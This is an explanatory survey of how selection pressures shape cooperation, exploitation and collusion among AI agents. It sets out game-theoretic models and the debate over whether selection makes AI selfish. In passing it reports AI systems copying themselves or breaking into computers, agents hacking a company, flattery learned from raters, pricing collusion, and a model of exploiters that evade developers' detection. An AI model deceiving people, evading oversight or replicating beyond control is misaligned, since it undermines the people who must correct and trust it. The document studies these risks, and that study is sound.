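# Selection pressures that shape cooperative behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

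## Cooperation, selection and the AI populations they act on

Selection pressures in multi-agent AI are the processes that make some kinds of AI agent more common than others in settings where agents interact. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal for a person or company by taking actions such as booking, bidding, negotiating, or writing and running code. Developers retrain agents and retire old versions, users switch from one agent to another, and companies run many copies of those that work. The agents that remain are therefore not a random sample of those that people have built. Researchers want to know which conditions favour agents that tend to cooperate with other agents and which favour agents that tend to exploit them.

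An agent cooperates when it gives up something of its own and others gain more than it loses. It defects when it gives up nothing and takes whatever benefit the others provide. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gives an example of defection in which an assistant books a restaurant by making many reservations and cancelling most of them at the last minute. Its user gets a good table, but the restaurants and other diners lose out. If every assistant did this, restaurants would presumably start demanding deposits, and all the users would be worse off than if no assistant had done it. This is a social dilemma, which *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) defines as a situation where nobody has a reason of their own to cooperate, though everyone would do best if all did.

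How an agent behaves in a social dilemma depends partly on its capabilities (what it can do) and partly on its dispositions, or propensities (what it tends to do). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* uses deception as an example, since an agent may be able to mislead a trading partner but hardly ever do it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the two are not fully independent, because an agent can become deceptive only once it can deceive reliably. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments because an agent that never exploits its partner may be disinclined to, or may have failed to notice that it could. If it failed to notice, the next, more capable model is likely to notice.

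Cooperativeness also differs from plain altruism. The Cooperative AI Foundation remarks in its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, that hardly anyone would deploy an agent that cooperates with everybody, including exploiters. If so, selection would keep most unconditional cooperators off the market.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and each agent's payoff depends on both choices. With the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent's payoff is as follows.

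| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 (reward) | 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Agent defects | 3 (temptation) | 1 (punishment) |

Defecting gives an agent 3 instead of 2 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects. Each agent therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, because 3 and 0 average only 1.5.

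The same game can also be described in terms of costs and benefits, which is often easier to work with. Each agent starts with 1 unit and can pay a cost c = 1 to give its partner a benefit b = 2. If both pay, each ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If neither pays, each keeps 1. If only one pays, the payer has 0 and the partner has 3. These are the four payoffs in the table. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* calls this the simplified prisoner's dilemma, and it is a dilemma whenever b > c > 0. Vallinder and Hughes use the same ratio in their experiments, where a recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. In this version cooperating costs exactly 1 whatever the partner does, whereas in prisoner's dilemmas generally the gain from defecting can depend on whether the partner cooperates.

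The four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma can support an argument about selection, but they are a poor test of how any particular language model will behave in deployment. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives several reasons. The models' training text very probably includes prisoner's dilemmas, small changes of wording that don't affect the payoffs alter what the models do, and models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently.

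### How selection gets a hold on AI agents

Selection in the biologist's sense requires little. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

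Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he counted cultural as well as biological inheritance. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection could therefore change the mix of agents even in a booming market with room for every AI product.

Vallinder and Hughes argue that language-model agents meet the conditions for evolution. The agents vary because they run on different models and people prompt them differently. Behaviour passes between them when earlier models influence later ones and when agents pick it up from each other's messages. Users and developers favour the agents that do their tasks better. One can add the simplest form of inheritance, which is copying a model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its prompt exactly.

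Inheritance is the condition most open to doubt when a developer trains a new model, because the new model may treat other agents quite differently from its predecessor. The strength of the resemblance has to be measured in each case, whereas copies of weights raise no such doubt. Agents can also pass on what they have learned, which genetic inheritance does not allow, and this speeds up adaptation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this Lamarckian evolution, after the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. In their mathematical model, a population that relies on selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour is rare at the start, and inherited learning removes that obstacle.

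Selection reaches AI agents through at least four channels, which differ in speed and in who does the choosing.

The earliest selection pressure on an agent is training against other agents. Developers train models by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to improve the score on some objective. Hammond and colleagues regard gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure on today's strongest systems, though they liken it more to the development of a single organism than to evolution. Where an agent's score depends on what other agents do, training still shapes how it treats them, and the effect depends heavily on how the agent is scored. If the developer rewards an agent for its lead over its partner, for example, mutual cooperation (2 against 2) and mutual defection (1 against 1) both score zero, while exploiting a cooperator scores +3. The objective then no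 longer rewards mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

Selection through the release of new models takes place over months, as developers keep some model lines and drop others. They presumably base these decisions on sales, benchmark results and complaints, so a model's conduct towards other companies' agents matters only as far as it affects those measures. Vallinder and Hughes divide their experiments into generations and suggest that a break between generations can represent the point when a provider changes the model or the prompt behind an underperforming agent.

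They offer another interpretation of the same break, in which users see that they are doing less well than their peers and choose a different agent to represent them. This is imitation among users, and it needs no new model. Since a prompt is only text, a company that got hold of a rival's negotiating set-up could copy it in an afternoon.

Agents are also easy to copy, so an operator who finds one that works can run a thousand more. Some systems now do part of this themselves. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. Behaviour can also spread without anybody choosing it. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments on "prompt infection", in which an agent that receives a malicious instruction forwards it to the next agent, which forwards it again.

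Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control what reproduces, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but hard to apply in governance until it has measurable thresholds. Training and release are mostly breeder settings, while imitation among users and self-copying are closer to ecosystem settings. Researchers dispute whether this makes AI evolution a serious threat (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026, *Reply to Boudry*).

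The channels may favour different behaviour. Lewontin's article describes a case in the mould *Aspergillus* where a mutant particle outgrows the normal one inside the cell, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Something similar seems possible with AI. A user choosing a single agent will prefer one that gets the better of other agents, while a firm choosing a whole team of agents will prefer one whose members don't do this to each other.

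Hammond and colleagues caution that selection pressure is not the same as competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. Two agents with fixed programs may compete fiercely for years without either type changing or spreading.

### Three rules for how a type spreads

Calculating the effect of selection requires a rule that turns payoffs into growth. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, provides several such rules. It treats the payoff from a game as fitness, which determines how fast a type spreads. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that types can spread by reproduction or imitation, and that imitators need only see who is doing well.

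The replicator dynamics is the simplest rule. It assumes a population so large that chance plays no part, and it makes each type's share grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

rate of change of a type's share = share × (payoff of the type − average payoff)

A type that earns more than average spreads, and it spreads faster the larger its lead.

Real populations are finite, so a fitter type can die out by chance. The Moran process allows for this. At each step it picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random, so the population size stays the same. Fitness is usually 1 − w + w × payoff, where w runs from 0 (payoffs make no difference) to 1 (only payoffs count). If all types have equal fitness, a single newcomer in a population of N eventually takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours a type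 if its probability of taking over is higher than that. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) proves that the replicator equation emerges from a process of this kind when the population is large and selection is weak.

Pairwise imitation is the most natural rule for users who copy one another. It picks a learner and a role model at random, and the learner adopts the role model's strategy with probability

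1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

where the gap is the role model's payoff minus the learner's and β is the intensity of selection. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* takes this curve from statistical mechanics, with β in the role of an inverse temperature. At β = 0 the learner tosses a coin. With a gap of 1 in the role model's favour, the learner copies with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5, the value that LaCroix and Mohseni chose for their model of AI researchers deciding whether to follow ethical guidelines. The learner sometimes copies a worse performer too: with the gap reversed, the probability at β = 1 is still 0.27.

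Hammond and colleagues interpret the intensity of selection in AI as the speed at which agents take up their peers' successful behaviour, or at which users and developers adopt and discard agents. Researchers can measure this intensity, but they can infer little about one population from a value measured in another.

Under these rules, a strategy that has died out cannot return unless the modeller adds a little random change, as LaCroix and Mohseni do. Assuming that lost strategies stay lost is tolerable for bacteria over a short time, but it fits less well with language models, which can write a new strategy or reinvent an old one when prompted.

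### What happens to cooperators in a one-shot game

Now suppose a large population of agents plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Paired agents meet only once and know nothing about each other. Some agents always cooperate and the rest always defect, and x is the share of cooperators.

A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 2, and otherwise earns 0, so its average payoff is 2x. A defector earns 3 with probability x and 1 with probability 1 − x, so its average is 3x + (1 − x) = 2x + 1. Cooperators therefore average 1 less than defectors, however common cooperators are.

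The average payoff over the whole population is 1 + x, and the replicator dynamics therefore reduces to

rate of change of x = −x(1 − x)

which is negative whenever both types are present. From an even split, the share of cooperators falls to 27 per cent after one unit of time, 12 per cent after two, and below 1 per cent after five. A population with 99 per cent cooperators holds out longer, but it drops to half after about 4.6 units and to 1 per cent after about 9.2. Meanwhile the average payoff sinks from 1.5 at the even split towards 1. The defectors lose as well, since they earn 2 at the even split and only 1 when there is no one left to exploit. They keep spreading because selection responds to their lead over the cooperators, and that lead never shrinks.

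Chance weakens this effect in small populations, but only when selection is weak. In a population of ten agents under pairwise imitation, the payoff gap is 1.22 rather than 1 because agents do not play against themselves. Traulsen and Hauert's formula gives a single cooperator among nine defectors a 0.054 probability of taking over the population at β = 0.1, about half the 0.1 it would have without selection. At β = 1, that probability falls to roughly 1 in 85,000, while a single defector among nine cooperators takes over with probability 0.71.

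Selection alone therefore destroys cooperation in this game, so cooperators need some other mechanism to survive. Suppose cooperators still incur the cost c in every encounter, but a fraction p of their partners cooperate with them, while defectors meet cooperation in a fraction q of their encounters. Cooperators then earn 2p and defectors earn 1 + 2q, so cooperators do better when p − q exceeds one half, which is c/b. Under random pairing, p and q are equal. Memory of earlier encounters, reputation and the freedom to leave a bad partner can each raise p above q, though in somewhat different ways. Fines and contracts change the payoffs instead of the encounters.

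### Cooperation among agents and benefit to people

The payoffs in all these calculations go to the agents or their owners, and the table leaves out effects on other people. Cooperation sometimes benefits those people too. Vallinder and Hughes mention agents that choose speeds and routes for self-driving cars, whose cooperation could reduce congestion and pollution for everybody on the road. But if the two players are pricing agents for rival shops, and "cooperate" means keeping the price high, the payoffs can still be 3, 2, 1 and 0 while cooperation makes customers pay more. The customers would be better off if the agents defected. Hammond and colleagues call this unwanted cooperation collusion and treat it as a failure separate from conflict.

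Whether cooperation survives selection is thus a separate question from whether it is good for people. In Lo and Zhao's model, when agents evaluate their own variants against a mistaken target, a wider search leads them to the wrong behaviour faster, even as their measured performance improves. Selection on realised outcomes can eventually correct the population in the model, though perhaps slowly. With the pricing agents, it is hard to see where a correction would come from, because the shops observe and select on profit.

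## The argument that selection makes AI agents selfish, and the replies

The best-known argument that selection will turn AI agents against people comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, builds it from four claims:

- AI development meets the conditions for natural selection.
- Competition weakens people's control over which AI systems spread.
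- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
- The mechanisms that lead animals to cooperate would not lead AIs to cooperate with humans.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He thinks careful developers could not prevent this on their own, because others would build less altruistic agents that outcompete theirs.

### Selfishness without intention

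Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it helps an organism or program spread its own information, often at the expense of others, and altruistic when it does the reverse. Neither requires intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, reaches its host without any planning by making an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person without a job is often selfish in the same sense.

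This sense of "selfish" is so wide that it includes a harmless translation program that increases the number of its own copies because people like its translations. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about cocker spaniels. It is simpler to say that breeders like floppy ears than to say that the spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. They would call an AI agent selfish in the ordinary sense only if its own continued existence were among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted.

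Selection favours selfishness in Hendrycks's wide sense almost by definition. His conclusion is alarming only if the agents that spread best also tend to do harm, so the case for alarm depends largely on his reasons for expecting that.

### Which traits would spread

Hendrycks uses Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. He expects variation because armies, companies and private users want different things from their agents. He sees inheritance even when a developer trains a new model from scratch, because the developer reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

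For the effect of selection he appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations. If copies are exact, it reduces to

change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative when they leave fewer. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator has a trait value of 1 and each defector 0. When the population is evenly split, cooperators earn an average payoff of 1 and defectors 2, so the covariance is −0.25 and the overall average payoff is 1.5. Dividing the first by the second gives a change of −0.17, so the share of cooperators falls from 50 to 33 per cent in one generation.

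Hendrycks thinks the equation applies to AI because it doesn't refer to genes. But whether the covariance is positive or negative depends on which agents people and markets keep, not on the equation itself.

Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect selection to favour harmful traits. Agents that only seem useful can spread just as well as agents that are useful. Developers reward models for answers that human raters believe to be true, so when the raters are wrong, training rewards the error and may teach flattery. If a company can easily switch off one system but has built another into its daily operations, it will more likely keep the second. And an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", and will do better whenever breaking the law undetected gives it an advantage. These reasons are plausible, but he presents them as speculation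 about future systems and does not measure any of the advantages.

### How competition could weaken control

People could in principle select against such traits, but Hendrycks thinks competition will make this hard. A company that checks every decision its agents make will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and after months without a correction the checks look unnecessary. The company then gives its agents vaguer goals and more resources, such as access to bank accounts. Hammond and colleagues likewise expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems with a human in the loop. Hendrycks adds that if AIs eventually design their successors, many generations could pass in minutes, and the original designers' intentions would soon have little influence.

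His historical evidence is that at each step from Deep Blue to today's language models, developers gave up some understanding of their systems in return for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could read. AlphaZero, a later game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself. Language models then acquired skills their developers had not anticipated, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

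This supports the claim that performance tends to win out over transparency, but it is weaker evidence of selfishness. Although a language model is much harder to inspect than Deep Blue, it doesn't follow that the model is more inclined to preserve itself or exploit anyone.

### Why evolved cooperation might leave humans out

Animals do cooperate, so Hendrycks has to explain why the mechanisms that lead them to cooperate would not also protect people from selfish AI agents. He considers reciprocity, kin selection, group selection and moral reasoning.

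Reciprocity means helping a partner who may return the favour, or helping in order to earn a good reputation. It benefits the helper only while the partner has something to offer. Hendrycks observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and AIs far more capable than people might have as little reason to cooperate with us, though they could still trade favours among themselves. This objection concerns a future in which AIs no longer need people. The owners of today's agents pay for the computers the agents run on and can switch them off, so humans still have something to offer in return for cooperation.

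Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if relatedness exceeds the cost of the help divided by its benefit. For example, if the cost is 1 and the benefit is 2, relatedness must exceed one half. Relatedness between a person and a program is practically zero. (Hendrycks reverses the inequality, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) He expects kin selection to make AIs nepotistic because they are much more closely related to one another than to us. Exact copies of one model would be the extreme case.

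Group selection favours groups whose members help one another, but for humans to benefit, mixed groups of humans and AIs would have to outcompete groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks doubts that they would once humans no longer contributed anything. He also points out that chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards outsiders.

Some people hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this hope depends on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that these truths are good for humans, and that AIs will act on them. A utilitarian AI might decide to replace people with machines that feel more pleasure. An AI that followed Kant would not kill people or lie to them, but it might not care whether they flourished.

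He is more hopeful about incentives, artificial consciences, and institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters.

Hendrycks's objections all concern how AIs would treat humans. They don't rule out cooperation among AIs, and in the cases of kin and group selection he expects that cooperation to come at our expense, which would be collusion on a very large scale. Elsewhere in the paper he warns that evolution could lock AIs in perpetual conflict, because exploiters tend to invade populations of altruists. Both could happen, for instance if closely related agents cooperated against everyone else. But Hendrycks doesn't work out when to expect collusion and when to expect conflict. That would depend on how often the same agents meet, what they know about each other and how closely related they are.

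### Breeding and selection in the wild

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the evolutionary argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They see AI moving in this direction through automated searches for better prompts and models, and through agents that reward or deploy themselves.

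They worry most about the open "ecosystem" setting, where human breeders lose control. Drawing on biology and on decades of experiments with evolving programs, they argue that selfish replication in the wild reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. They suggest that evolvable AI could be a major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

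None of this requires great intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain. A program that copied itself efficiently would compete with people for shared resources long before it could match their intelligence.

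Müller and his co-authors don't regard breeding as safe either. Farmers have mostly selected for traits, such as higher milk yield, that don't help animals escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might also make a system better at deceiving them. And if control over reproduction is imperfect, selection will favour whatever gets around it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

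The three researchers propose to restrict which systems can replicate, to treat model variants as genetic material, and to change selection pressures so that deception disadvantages an agent. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". This would be hard to reconcile with the common practice of publishing a model's weights for anyone to download and copy. Rana and Singh propose a more modest starting point, an "evolvability risk assessment" of both the model and the whole system of agents around it.

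### The reply that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He starts from Lewontin's minimal definition, under which dog breeding counts as natural selection, and then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. This process involved variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness.

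They also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. AI engineers borrow improvements from rival systems, make large changes in one step, and can partly predict what a change will do. Natural selection typically works through many small changes within separate lines of descent. These differences make biology a poorer guide to AI, but they aren't necessarily reassuring. If a manipulative sales technique won one company customers, its rivals could copy the technique straight away.

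Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI systems still met this standard when they wrote. People decided which systems to build and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. People also have an obvious interest in removing systems that show signs of deceit or a drive to dominate.

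The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma give a rough idea of how thorough this weeding would have to be. Suppose that in each generation developers catch and withdraw a fraction d of the agents that exploit others, and that users copy the remaining agents in proportion to their earnings. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator leaves copies in proportion to 2x and an exploiter in proportion to (1 − d)(2x + 1). Cooperators gain ground only if

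d > 1/(2x + 1)

In this simple model, developers must catch more than 36 per cent of exploiters when nine agents in ten cooperate, more than half when the population is evenly split, and more than 83 per cent when only one agent in ten cooperates. It is therefore easier to keep a population cooperative than to make it cooperative once exploiters are common.

The same model shows how selection can favour exploiters that evade detection. At an even split with d = 0.6, exploiters leave 0.8 copies for every copy cooperators leave, so they decline. A rare kind of exploiter that developers catch only 30 per cent of the time would leave 1.4 copies and spread. Developers could stop it by improving their tests, so the outcome depends on whether tests improve faster than evasion does.

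Boudry and Friederich discuss a more dramatic form of evasion, in which an agent understands how people select AIs and hides its selfishness. They object that such an agent must already be selfish, so its scheming cannot explain how selfishness evolved. For selfishness to evolve, agents would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers ever responding effectively. This is a fair objection to the account of scheming agents, but it doesn't apply to the simpler process in the model, in which some exploiters are harder to catch and their copies inherit the difference. That process doesn't require exploiters to want to survive or hide.

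Boudry and Friederich also caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed AI systems for lethality, as some people have bred dogs to fight. The distinction also matters in ordinary markets, where the assistant that overbooks restaurants may be perfectly obedient to its user. As Hammond and colleagues point out, giving every user a well-aligned agent does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Domestication can protect whoever does the breeding, but other people benefit only if the breeder considers their interests or the law forces the breeder to.

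Boudry and Friederich agree that it could be very dangerous if AIs began copying themselves without human supervision, which they call "going feral". Even then, they suggest, sufficiently intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of being shaped by blind selection.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry replied to Müller and his co-authors in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a short PNAS commentary in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. Müller and his colleagues answered in PNAS, and Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?*

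The three researchers argue that developers can judge complex systems only by testing their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because a flaw in a model is present in every copy, whereas a flaw in one dog affects only that dog. Even if a model passes a thousand independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A model that handled a million similar tasks a day could then fail about 3,000 times daily.

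They also disagree about deception. Müller and his co-authors say that deceptive AIs could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation, which would make evolution in the wild possible. Boudry thinks language models produce only the appearance of deception. A moth's misleading wing pattern serves the moth's genes because it affects how many copies of them survive. He argues that once a company has deployed a language model, the model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

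That last claim seems too strong. Developers choose which models to keep and improve, and users choose which to pay for. If users prefer an assistant that flatters them, or raters give high marks to convincing mistakes, then misleading people does help a model spread. As with the moth, this can happen without any intention to deceive.

Müller and his co-authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so, as evidence that the threat is near. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. Evolution also requires variation as well as copying. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses replicate without mutating, which leaves selection few differences to act on. The same would be true of exact copies of a model, unless their prompts, memories or code came to differ.

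Boudry adds that AI systems have only narrow, programmed goals and sit idle until someone asks them for something. A reader of his essay replied that agents already pursue goals over longer and longer periods, and mentioned the 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models hacked the company Hugging Face. Agents can do this kind of harm without having been selected for survival. This fits Boudry's view that evolution isn't the source of today's problems, but it also means that the lack of an evolved drive doesn't make an agent harmless.

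The remaining dispute is mainly about values. Müller and his co-authors invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks the principle doesn't account for what people lose by going without a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops as examples. He accepts that truly catastrophic risks may be an exception, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. In practice, both sides want people to keep control of replication.

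### What evidence would bear on the dispute

Hammond and colleagues treat selection more cautiously, as one of seven risk factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Under selection, they list undesirable dispositions from competition, undesirable dispositions from human data, and undesirable capabilities.

Finding a deceptive agent is not enough to support Hendrycks's argument, because a model may have learned to deceive from text written by people, even if no agent ever competed with another. To test the argument, researchers would need to start with a varied group of agents, let one copy of the group compete under selection and another reproduce at random, and check whether deception becomes more common in the competing group. Hammond and colleagues recommend both simulating selection pressures and testing agents against diverse partners.

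If Hendrycks is right, agents that mislead users or exploit outsiders should gain market share even after complaints, fines and withdrawals. If his critics Boudry and Friederich are right, developers and customers should drop those agents often enough to cancel the advantage. The answer may differ between markets, because customers notice a bad translation sooner than an unfair price.

Records of how companies use agents could test the claim that competition weakens control. That claim would gain support if firms removed human approval steps soon after their rivals did, and if firms with fewer checks grew faster. To test the claim that breeding for intelligence undermines control, researchers could measure how often evaluators catch planted or known misbehaviour in successive models. If the detection rate fell as capability rose, that would favour Müller and his co-authors, while a steady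 or rising rate would favour Boudry.

The clearest evidence of evolution would be a line of AI agents that kept copying itself outside any developer's control, with heritable differences that affected which copies survived. Researchers would have to follow it for several generations, because a single escaped copy could spread widely without evolving.

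## Mathematical models of direct reciprocity under selection

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists it as one of five mechanisms that let cooperation evolve where selection would otherwise oppose it, along with kin selection, indirect reciprocity, network reciprocity and group selection. Direct reciprocity requires agents to meet repeatedly and remember earlier meetings. A purchasing agent that deals with the same supplier's agent every week and keeps a record of past orders meets both requirements.

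### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and one that cooperated at random half the time. Programs were ranked by their average payoff. Axelrod received 14 entries for his first tournament and 63 for his second, and tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated at once, forgave a partner who returned to cooperation, did not try to outscore anyone and was easy to understand.

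In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant, which periodically checks whether its partner is worth cooperating with, won another 31 per cent.

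The other entries in the second tournament suited tit-for-tat, because entrants knew it had won the first and many wrote programs that would get on well with it. About 75 per cent of all moves were therefore cooperative. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top 16. Most of the new leaders were computer-optimised strategies that cooperated with one another and exploited weaker programs. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

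A round-robin tournament also differs from selection because every program stays in the field however badly it does. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, note that tit-for-tat never wins a pairing, since it never defects more often than its partner. It would have done poorly in a knockout competition. Under selection, weak strategies disappear, and the survivors have to do well against each other.

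### When tit-for-tat survives selection

Suppose that after each round, two agents interact again with probability δ, the continuation probability. They then play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or five when δ = 0.8. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent's expected total is as follows.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays tit-for-tat | 10 | 4 |
| Agent always defects | 7 | 5 |

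Over five rounds, two reciprocators each earn 2 per round. When a defector meets a reciprocator, the defector earns 3 and the reciprocator earns 0 in the first round, then both earn 1 in each of the remaining four.

In a population of reciprocators, a defector therefore earns 7 where everyone else earns 10, and it cannot spread. For other values of δ, tit-for-tat resists constant defection if

2/(1 − δ) > 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

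which simplifies to δ > 1/2, or δ > c/b in terms of costs and benefits. This is a case of the general condition that partners must cooperate with cooperators more often than with defectors, by a margin greater than c/b. Among reciprocators, a cooperator meets cooperation in every round. A defector meets it only in the opening round, which makes up a fraction 1 − δ of play. The margin is δ.

Constant defection is also stable. A lone reciprocator among defectors earns 4, while each defector earns 5. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population, they average 4 + 6x and defectors average 5 + 2x, so reciprocators spread only when x exceeds one quarter. Under the replicator dynamics, a population that starts with 20 per cent reciprocators loses them all, and one that starts with 30 per cent ends up with only reciprocators. With these payoffs, the threshold is (1 − δ)/δ, so it falls to 11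 per cent at δ = 0.9 and rises to 67 per cent at δ = 0.6. Reciprocity therefore starts much more easily in a marketplace whose agents keep dealing with the same partners than in one where they rarely meet twice.

When pricing agents for rival shops match each other's price cuts, they are playing something close to tit-for-tat, which can keep prices high by the same arithmetic.

García and Traulsen describe how reciprocity can also erode. When everybody cooperates, agents that would retaliate earn exactly as much as agents that never would, so chance alone can make unconditional cooperators common. At δ = 0.8, a defector earns 15 from an unconditional cooperator and 7 from a reciprocator. Once unconditional cooperators exceed three eighths of the population, it earns more than the 10 that residents earn from one another. Defection then spreads, and reciprocators have to establish themselves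 again. Developers could cause the same erosion even without chance, because an agent that has lost its ability to retaliate performs just as well in tests against cooperative partners.

They warn more broadly that results like these depend on which strategies the modeller includes. Cooperation was lower when they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move than when they included only tit-for-tat, constant defection and unconditional cooperation. They also think it unlikely that companies will fully disclose how their agents work, so perhaps nobody has a complete list of the strategies in a real market.

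### A lone reciprocator among defectors

A single reciprocator cannot spread in an infinite population, but in a finite one luck may carry reciprocators past one quarter of the population, after which selection favours them. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) calculated when this possibility makes a lone reciprocator more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, whose probability is 1/N in a population of N agents. For weak selection and a large population, they found the one-third rule, which requires reciprocators to earn more than defectors when one third of the population are reciprocators.

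The example meets the one-third rule, because its threshold of one quarter is below one third. When reciprocators make up a third of the population, they average a payoff of 6, compared with 5.67 for defectors. With these payoffs, the condition holds whenever δ exceeds three quarters, which means more than four rounds on average. By Nowak and colleagues' formula, the population must also have more than 11 agents. They explain that in smaller groups, helping a competitor is too great a disadvantage.

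Even when the rule holds, reciprocators have only a slight advantage. In a Moran process with 20 agents and w = 0.01, a lone reciprocator takes over with probability 0.0506, compared with 0.05 for a neutral newcomer. If payoffs alone determine fitness (w = 1), the probability falls to 0.041, below the neutral value. Reciprocators are much better at resisting invasion than at invading. At w = 1, a lone defector among 19 reciprocators takes over with probability only 0.007, so a population that switched between the two types through rare random changes would spend most of its time cooperating.

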